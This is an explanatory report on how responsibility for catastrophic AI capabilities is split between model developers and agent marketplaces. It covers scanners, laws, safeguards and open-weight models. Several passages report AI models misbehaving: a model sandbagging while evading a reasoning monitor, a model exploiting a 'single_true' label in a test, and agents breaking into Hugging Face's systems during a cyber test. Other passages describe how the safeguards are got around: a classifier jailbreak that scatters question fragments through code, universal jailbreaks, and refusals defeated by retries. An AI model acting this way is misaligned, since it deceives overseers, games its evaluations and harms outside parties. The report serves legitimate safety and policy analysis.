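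That figure overstates the disagreement between those two scanners. SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills as static analysis, so the overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. VirusTotal and static analysis are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, and they really did disagree. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586, or 6.5%.

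The scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub classed as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. No scanner had flagged 50 of them, and ClawHub's review judged those malicious from other information, such as the publisher's history. ClawHub's verdicts come from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in nearly every case, so the comparison can't show which scanner is right.

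Holzbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern with other tools. Scanners failed between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, and only 33 were flagged by all five.

Many of the flags were probably false alarms. The researchers took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill and compared each skill with the documentation and code of the project around it. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two people inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged all 18 harmless. The method could miss an attacker who built a convincing project around a malicious skill. It also left out skills from ClawHub, which hosts skills itself, so they have no surrounding project to compare.

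Cost therefore explains why marketplaces don't run uplift tests, but it doesn't fully explain why they don't check for catastrophic capabilities at all. Operators already use rough, inconsistent malware scans to decide what needs a closer look. A rough scan for skills about pathogens or attacks on power grids, like the one Jiang and colleagues ran, would cost about as much.

SkillSpector partly assesses what a skill lets an agent do. Its advisories often concern a skill's "blast radius", meaning how much damage it could do if something went wrong. It gave its top risk score of 100 to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, though ClawHub still rated that skill clean. The score reflected the skill's access to the user's account and did not test for dangerous knowledge or abilities.

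### Rules that resemble those of older software stores

Some marketplace rules resemble those of phone app stores. OpenAI's plugin guidelines reject copycat designs, restrict advertising and set conditions for checkout. Apple's App Store also has rules against copycats and treats sales of physical goods differently from sales of digital ones.

OpenClaw's rules for ClawHub publishers protect the registry in a similar way. They bar people from republishing someone else's skill or brand assets, inflating download and star counts, and flooding search results with near-identical listings. Any store needs rules like these, because customers stop trusting its rankings if sellers can manipulate them.

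Many of the recommended security defences also come from older systems. Signing each release and fixing the exact version of every component, for example, are practices from registries where programmers share code, such as npm and PyPI. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare today's skill marketplaces to the "Wild West" years of those registries and advise operators to learn from them. OWASP's ten risks for agent skills are malicious skills, supply-chain compromise, excessive permissions, misleading metadata, unsafe loading of data, weak isolation, unmanaged updates, poor scanning, lack of governance, and reuse across platforms. None of them concerns a skill that works as described and makes an agent more dangerous to others.

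Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found problems similar to those in agent marketplaces: weak vetting, incomplete disclosure of permissions, and changes that developers made after approval. Developers can also change a remote MCP server after approval.

No operator has said that it took its rules from an app store, so this explanation is inferred from the resemblance between their rules. It would account for why the original rules had no capability tests. A photo editor or calculator has a fixed set of functions that a reviewer can list and try out. What an agent gains from a listing also depends on the model that uses it, a factor older stores never had to consider.

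The app-store precedent explains less well why marketplaces still don't check for catastrophic capabilities. Operators have written new rules, such as bans on hidden instructions and Anthropic's rules for physical equipment, to address hazards that app stores never faced. So they can depart from that precedent when they see a reason to.

### Legal duties about catastrophic risk fall on model developers

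California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements and must publish a frontier framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

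The Act's threshold for catastrophe is lower than OpenAI's. It covers a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

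New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so it too applies to large developers of frontier models and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also puts its duties on developers of large models.

The EU AI Act uses a lower computing threshold. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate other models. The provider of such a model must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering, and evaluate it, including through adversarial testing.

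A company that only lists other people's agents doesn't train a model, so none of these duties applies to it. OpenClaw's registry is the clearest example among the six marketplaces. The laws may well cover the companies behind the other five as model developers, but their duties would concern their own models, not the listings in their stores.

Other parts of EU law are more relevant to marketplaces. An operator might count as a "distributor" under the AI Act, but distributors' duties mainly concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These duties consist largely of checking that the provider has done the required paperwork. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to collect identifying information about their traders and to act on notices of illegal content. Duties like these encourage the identity checks and content rules that marketplaces already have.

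Lawmakers considered models' use of outside tools. California's definition excludes harm involving a frontier model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This implies that a developer should consider harm to which its model did materially contribute, even if someone else's tool was also involved. The EU Act includes "the tools it has access to" among the criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. These provisions could lead a developer to test its model with typical listings, but they don't require anyone to examine a particular listing.

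The law can't be the original reason for the division of labour. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frontier frameworks in 2023, before any of these duties applied, and both focused on models. But the law does give companies an incentive to keep the division, because testing their models meets a legal duty and testing the listings in their marketplaces would not.

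## The case for handling catastrophic capability at the model layer

Whatever the law requires, there is also an argument that model developers are the right people to deal with catastrophic risk. It has four premises:

1. A dangerous ability comes mostly from the model, not from the tools and instructions around it.
2. The developer can measure that ability, with strong tools attached to the model.
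3. Safeguards attached to the model follow it into every agent that calls it.
4. A marketplace has neither the information nor the expertise to do this work, and for biology it may have no safe way to test.

If all of this is true, one careful check at the source is better than thousands of weak checks on listings.

Some test results support the claim that the ability comes mostly from the model, at least for cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded at up to 31.5% of a benchmark that asks models to exploit recently disclosed software flaws. Two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored 5.5% and zero. The comparison varied the model but not the tools, so it can't show how much the weaker models would have gained from better tools, which is the main objection critics of the argument raise.

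### Measuring the ability

OpenAI tested Astra with tools well beyond a chat window. In one assessment, the company's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. They ran it in the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with web access, debugging tools, the browser's source code and up to 64 subagents working on parts of the task. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

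Developers can also test a model without its refusals, which few outsiders can do. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. It set its warning level at 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra got 63% right, but many of its other responses were refusals, and the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted those as correct. An outsider who tested only the released model could have concluded that it knew less than the experts.

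Counting every refusal as a correct answer probably overstates what a model knows. For its harder biology tests, OpenAI therefore used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained to answer requests that the released model would refuse. It also gave a helpful-only version to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on capability, because better prompts, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more.

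Skilled testers can also reach different results. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI asked to test Astra, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind that OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on, but OpenAI's own experts reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both findings could be right, because the two groups used different targets and test environments.

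A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection while doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows only that Astra could hide its abilities when instructed to.

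Developers are clearly better placed than marketplaces to measure what a model can do. But the argument also requires their measurements to be good enough that checks on listings would add little, and a lower bound on a model's capabilities isn't enough to show that.

### How safeguards reach a third-party agent

Suppose a company sells a security agent on a cloud marketplace. The agent runs on Astra through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model. A customer tells the agent to break into a hospital's network. On every pass of the agent's loop, the scaffold sends text to OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can apply several safeguards there, whoever wrote the scaffold:

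1. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, including requests that someone has disguised.
2. Fast classifiers, which are small models that sort text into categories, scan each conversation for sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For higher-risk uses, another set watches patterns in Astra's internal activity and can pause an answer while Astra is still writing it.
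3. If a classifier flags the conversation, a slower model reads it, decides whether it fits a category of serious threat, and blocks the answer if so.
4. OpenAI looks for patterns across an account's activity, such as repeated attempts to link several exploits together. It can then apply stricter refusals, restrict access, or suspend the account.

The hospital's attacker would probably get a refusal, and the agent might receive an error message instead of an answer. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, if the agent's vendor attaches a separate identifier to each customer's requests, OpenAI can cut off only the customer responsible, after a human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the vendor's whole organisation. A vendor with 500 customers and no identifiers could therefore lose service for all of them because of one. This gives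 vendors a strong reason to tell their customers apart, even if the marketplace doesn't require it.

Anthropic's safeguards work in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. The attacker breaks a harmful question into fragments, scatters them through a file of computer code, and asks the model to put them together and answer in disguised form. The input looks like ordinary code to the classifier that reads it, and the answer looks close to gibberish to a second classifier that reads only the output. Anthropic's researchers responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the input. The attack is especially relevant to agents because they routinely read long files and tool results, which offer many places to hide fragments.

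OpenAI also tests how Astra responds to harmful requests when it can act through connected plugins. According to the system card, Astra recognised potential harm in such requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. These tests measure whether the model behaves safely with plugins, not whether a plugin makes it more capable.

The safeguards don't cover every agent equally. OpenAI has a separate monitor for misalignment, which looks for actions that the user didn't authorise, such as deleting files or moving private data. OpenAI doesn't apply it to Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of its interfaces for developers, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In a newer interface, the monitor also covers requests that store no history, but it can't join them into one record or pause the conversation automatically. An agent's builder chooses the interface and so partly decides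 how much OpenAI can see and stop.

None of this applies to an agent that runs on an open-weight model on someone's own computer, because the developer never receives the requests.

### How much misuse the safeguards stop

The newest published figures come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. The table shows what each test found about misuse and the burden on legitimate users. A "dual-use" request could serve either a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

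| Safeguard and test | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's trained refusals, on OpenAI's biology tests | Safe responses to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones | Wrongly refused 2.2% |
| Astra's trained refusals, on hacking prompts written to defeat them | Refused 91.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) | Not part of the test |
| Astra with its safeguards, on SecureBio's biology test | Refused 82.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 66.2%) | Refused 4.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 1%) |
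| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Nobody got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions in over 1,700 hours of attacks | Flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic |

At the 0.05% rate, the classifiers flag about one exchange in 2,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the previous version, reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7% in computation. Cunningham and colleagues' newer design also uses less than one-fortieth of the computation of a version that ran one large classifier on every exchange. This reduction matters for agents because a single task can involve many calls to the model.

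SecureBio's 4.7% and Anthropic's 0.05% can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Anthropic's is a share of all requests to Claude, most of which have nothing to do with weapons, so it would be low even if the classifier blocked many biologists. SecureBio's covers only the harmless requests in a biology test, so it is a better guide to what a working biologist might experience.

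The 82.9% figure is also less reassuring when someone can keep asking. If each attempt at a harmful question had an independent 17.1% chance of getting an answer, someone who asked ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.829¹⁰, or about 85%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. SecureBio also warned in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model does give can vary in risk. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI also relies on account monitoring. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives the company many chances to notice.

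Determined experts can still get past safeguards at the model layer. With substantial effort and automated tools, people working outside Anthropic's bounty programme found "universal jailbreaks", methods that work on most harmful questions in a field, against an intermediate version of the 2026 classifiers. In its own searches, OpenAI found new ways to get help with exploits from Astra, then worked to block them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

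A successful jailbreak may also leave the attacker with a weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two disguising techniques. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and 32.3% with the other. They caution that attackers could probably develop methods that reduce the model's performance less.

All of these are test results. Developers can't easily measure the share of real misuse they stop, because they can't count what they fail to detect.

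### OpenAI's staged access to cyber capabilities

A classifier can't distinguish a criminal's request to break into a hospital's network from the same request by a tester the hospital has hired. Developers can partly solve this by checking who the user is and relaxing the safeguards for people they trust. OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI has trained specifically for security research. Applicants go through identity checks and attest that their work is authorised, and OpenAI monitors how they use the models. Since 1 September 2026, it has required individual members to log in with hardware security keys.

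OpenAI released Astra's abilities in stages:

- When it announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical level, it limited full use of the cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.
- On 3 September, it released Astra with full safeguards to a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would follow within days.
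- It planned to widen access to advanced defensive work through Daybreak Blue after that.
- On 5 November, it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) says that it went first to a limited number of those customers, with additional identity and account checks.

The difference between tiers is large. Security teams often write a small working attack, called a proof of concept, to check whether a flaw is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of these proof-of-concept tasks, compared with 92% for Astra with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on systems whose owners had given permission, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These were legitimate tasks, so the figures also measure how much ordinary defensive work the standard safeguards block. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra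 fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced requests.

In an earlier test, GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals blocked nearly all of those advanced requests without help from the classifiers around the model. The model completed 1.5% of the requests with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removed the classifiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95%.

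Defenders have complained that model restrictions hinder their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with safeguards removed. OpenAI has been widening access in response to demand for defensive tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its models.

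OpenAI approves access to restricted models for a particular person or service, project, model and product, so the author of a marketplace listing can't get around this by naming a restricted model in the listing's code. A skill should therefore run with the access of whoever installs it. But if a vendor hosts a whole agent and calls the model through its own approved project, OpenAI presumably has to rely more on the vendor to know its customers.

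OpenAI also limits one plugin to approved teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). The plugin is for Daybreak Defense Factory, which investigates vulnerabilities and prepares fixes. So a company that runs both the model and the marketplace can restrict a sensitive listing to approved users.

Approved users can still attach other people's tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a technical page for developers, lists skills and MCP servers among the features that its restricted model supports. OpenAI's guide to cybersecurity checks says that approval for a model doesn't configure the customer's tools or define which systems the customer may test. It advises customers to check each sensitive tool call against the work they have permission to do, and to block the call if nobody is available to review it. A vetted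 tester could install a malicious skill by mistake, and that skill would then steer a model that refuses less than usual. To prevent this, OpenAI depends on its customers and on the malware checks of the marketplace that supplied the skill.

### What a tester would need and what a submission contains

The easiest way to judge the claim that marketplaces can't do this work is to compare a real capability test with a real submission. The table compares OpenAI's tests of Astra with the form developers use to submit a connector, as Anthropic describes it.

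| What a tester needs | OpenAI's tests of Astra | Anthropic's connector form |
|---|---|---|
| The model | OpenAI's own, including versions with fewer refusals | No field, though Anthropic knows that its users will run Claude |
| The prompts | Tasks that specialists wrote to resemble steps towards serious harm | Any prompts built into the server, and its main intended uses |
| The other tools installed | Chosen by the testers, including web search, code tools and protein models | No field |
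| A standard for comparison | Scores of human experts, or levels informed by a survey of specialists | No field |
| Domain experts | Virologists, other laboratory scientists and security researchers | An automatic scan for policy compliance, and sometimes a review by a person |
| Controlled facilities | Isolated computer systems, and data from laboratories that had already done the experiments | A web address for the server, and confirmation that the author has run every tool |

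The form's other steps cover the developer's company, how users log in, privacy, and who controls the underlying service. Developers must also accept seven policy statements on subjects such as financial transactions, prompt injection and AI-generated media. A reviewer can learn from this what a connector is for and whether it works, but not which other connectors a user will install alongside it or what that user will ask for. A reviewer of a finished agent on a cloud marketplace may also not know which model the agent uses.

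Some tests in biology would also be unsafe to run. If a connector lets an agent order work from a contract laboratory, the most direct test would be to have an agent try to order something dangerous, which no responsible reviewer would do.

OpenAI avoids this by using stand-ins. In one test, a model predicts how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses let the viruses enter the cells of various mammals. Academics had already done the laboratory work at the appropriate biosafety level, using altered viruses that could not reproduce. In another test, a model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria, and not people, will evolve. A marketplace could in principle use tests like these, but OpenAI got unpublished data for them from outside researchers. If the data had been published, a model might have seen the answers in training.

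Such tests are also easy to design badly. In an older test, a model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of Astra worked out that only one did, because a label in the test's software contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

Testing hacking ability is itself risky. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, while taking a cyber test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. If a leading developer could lose control of such a test, a marketplace that ran similar tests on many listings would need strong isolation of its own.

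### Companies that run a marketplace and also develop models

Five of the six marketplace operators belong to companies with frontier frameworks, so their staff may have colleagues who know how to test for catastrophic capabilities. The claim that marketplaces lack this expertise might therefore seem odd.

Defenders of the division can fairly reply that marketplace staff still see only the listing. Google's published process, for example, includes no step for sending an agent to the people who test Gemini. But this is a weak reason to keep the current practice. A company could refer unusual listings to its specialists, and OpenAI has already connected a plugin to its vetting of users. Companies can also bring in outside experts, as OpenAI did with SecureBio and Irregular.

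The lack of information is harder to fix. Even a specialist who received the laboratory connector would have to guess which model, tools and requests it would be used with. Companies that run the agent's host application can at least see which connectors a user has installed. A small registry such as ClawHub can't see this and doesn't have the staff, so the argument against marketplace testing is strongest for small registries.

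### Regulating models or regulating uses

Policymakers face a similar choice between rules for models and rules for what people do with them.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for rules on the most advanced models. They wrote that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that it is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is available. Abilities can also spread quickly to other groups, for example if a developer releases a model openly or someone steals it. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and perhaps licences. The difficulty of preventing misuse supports early action by the developer, but it also suggests that safeguards on a released model won't be enough.

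Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. She called this approach "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the uses that pose the greatest risks to people. Under it, a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face lighter rules than a system that helps decide who gets credit or a job.

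When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models, in September 2024, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He warned that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to large models but relies mainly on transparency.

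The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will add a link to a fake login page. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email filters that can check the link.

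The EU AI Act regulates both AI uses and AI models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal focused on uses such as hiring, and legislators added duties for providers of general-purpose models during the negotiations.

Rules about how models are used are weak against catastrophic harm because someone who wants to release a pathogen will ignore them, whereas regulators can inspect and fine a company that screens job applicants. This favours safeguards that work before anyone breaks a rule, and the model is one place to put them. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context is strongest for cyberattack, where defenders and criminals need the same exploit. Daybreak is one response, since it gives the developer some information about who is asking, but OpenAI leaves users to judge the tools they attach.

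## The case that the division leaves a gap

Critics of the model-layer argument point out that tools can give a model new abilities after its developer has finished testing it. An agent can also run on a model whose safeguards don't work, and nobody assesses what several individually harmless listings could do together. Defenders of the current division have a reply to each objection, but some replies are stronger than others.

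### Tools that people add after the developer's tests

The worry about added tools is older than agent marketplaces. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training run, covering tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for a short round of extra training.

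Each technique came with its own tests, and ten extra points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten on a coding test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance.
2. Add the technique and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the compute a model would need to reach the better result without the technique.
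4. Divide C′ by C to get the "compute-equivalent gain".

One example in the review is Toolformer, a fairly small model whose developers taught it to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those questions, learning to use tools therefore helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Most of the techniques in the review helped as much as a more than fivefold increase.

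The techniques were also cheap. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Far more organisations could spend $5,000 on a model than could spend $50 million. Davidson and colleagues concluded that people outside the developer could extend a model's abilities, perhaps in ways nobody had anticipated.

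These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single figure. Gains from a tool are also often narrow. For example, a calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not its virology.

Researchers have noticed that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough. This partly supports the division, because it makes the model the deciding factor. But it also means that a listing can become more dangerous without any change to its text. A skill that did nothing for a model in 2025 might help its successor, and a reviewer who approved the skill in 2025 could not have tested for that.

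Recent results for GPT-6 Astra illustrate how much a scaffold can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In the standard scaffold, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. Its best score was 99.9% in the other scaffold, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The difference was larger on Astra's "low" reasoning setting, where it scored 17.5% in the standard scaffold and 98.0% in the other.

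The two scores show that a test in one scaffold can badly underestimate what the same model achieves in another. The benchmark does not measure dangerous capabilities, though. Its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, as ARC Prize points out, and a high score is no evidence that a model could help make a pathogen.

OpenAI had already run into this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes getting much better results from the model by retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations. People outside the developer may be able to do the same. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claims a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The two figures may come from different puzzles, because ARC Prize does not release the puzzles behind its official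 scores to everyone.

Some evidence comes from hacking tasks, which are closer to catastrophic capability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimated the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the estimate was 3.1 hours. It rose to 10.5 hours when the model retried its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

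Among models released since 2024, this measure has doubled about every 5.7 months. The 3.4-fold increase from spending more on the same model therefore equals about ten months of progress. Part of the gain may come from the second attempt, because the researchers reran only the failures, but real attackers can also try again.

None of these experiments tested a marketplace listing, and giving a model a larger budget is different from giving it a tool. The most direct test would give the same model a dangerous task with and without a particular listing. There is little public evidence of that kind, especially in biology. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared people with and without AI, so it can't show what tools add to a model.

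Developers can reply that they already test with tools, as OpenAI did with Astra, and leave a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer applies protective measures at a level of ability below the one it considers hazardous. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it acted on Astra's hacking ability before confirming that the model had reached the Critical level.

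This is a good reply for a model that has already crossed a threshold. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so another hacking tool can't move Astra into a higher category, and the company's strictest safeguards should already apply.

This reply is weaker for a model just below a threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of its second threshold for biology and chemistry, but a connector to protein design software, combined with well-written instructions, might bring the model closer to it. Whether Anthropic's judgement still held would then depend on whether its testers had used comparable tools. They may well have, but they can't have tried everything that people will list later.

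A margin can cover those later additions only if it is large enough, and nobody knows how large it needs to be. Davidson and colleagues could not say how the gains change as models grow, or how much several techniques improve a model together. Since the frameworks mostly define their thresholds in words, staff must judge how much room to leave without a reliable estimate of what outsiders will add.

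### Agents on models without working safeguards

A model developer's classifiers and account monitoring don't cover an agent that runs on a downloaded open-weight model. A vendor could build such an agent and sell it through a cloud marketplace, and Google Cloud doesn't require the vendor to name the model. Trained refusals can also weaken. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang and colleagues found that models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests come through an installed skill.

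How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. Researchers usually measure how far they lag behind closed models by the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. The research organisation Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses Chinese open-weight models.

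| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
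| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to two closed models, GPT-5.2 in general ability and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, and based its July figures on their release dates. The estimates differ partly because the organisations used different tests and models. None measures ability in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

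AISI had models attempt 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models try to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full abilities, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

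The lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, according to AISI, so it had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch's October estimate of 6 to 7 months is at the upper end of AISI's range. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against this kind of projection, because it can't predict from its tests whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

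The Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai thought the model so capable at exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a test in which Anthropic asked models to attack known flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced complete, working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, one of the closed models behind the April jump, produced 56. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but the result fits Z.ai's own assessment.

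Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, looks much further behind on the same benchmark. CAISI scored it at 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. CAISI's score measures how far a model gets through the stages of an attack, whereas Anthropic counts only complete attacks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) summarises independent tests of GLM-5.3 by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra for OpenAI. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model had used code memorised in training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the results may overstate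 its ability to find flaws in code it has never encountered.

Memorization is less likely to explain a result that Epoch AI published on 29 October. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

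The safeguards on these models did little to stop the testers. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. Anthropic's researchers modified GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and still did most of its ordinary tasks, according to Kumari. If a closed model were this easy to misuse, its developer could add classifiers or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

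Government reviews may not close this gap either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk, does not appear to cover open models so far.

The best reply to this objection is that people can get open-weight models without a marketplace. If a cloud marketplace rejected every agent that ran on GLM-5.3, a criminal could still download the model and connect it to free hacking tools. Cost would not be much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, versus $85 for the closed models in its comparison. A ban would also affect defenders. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents.

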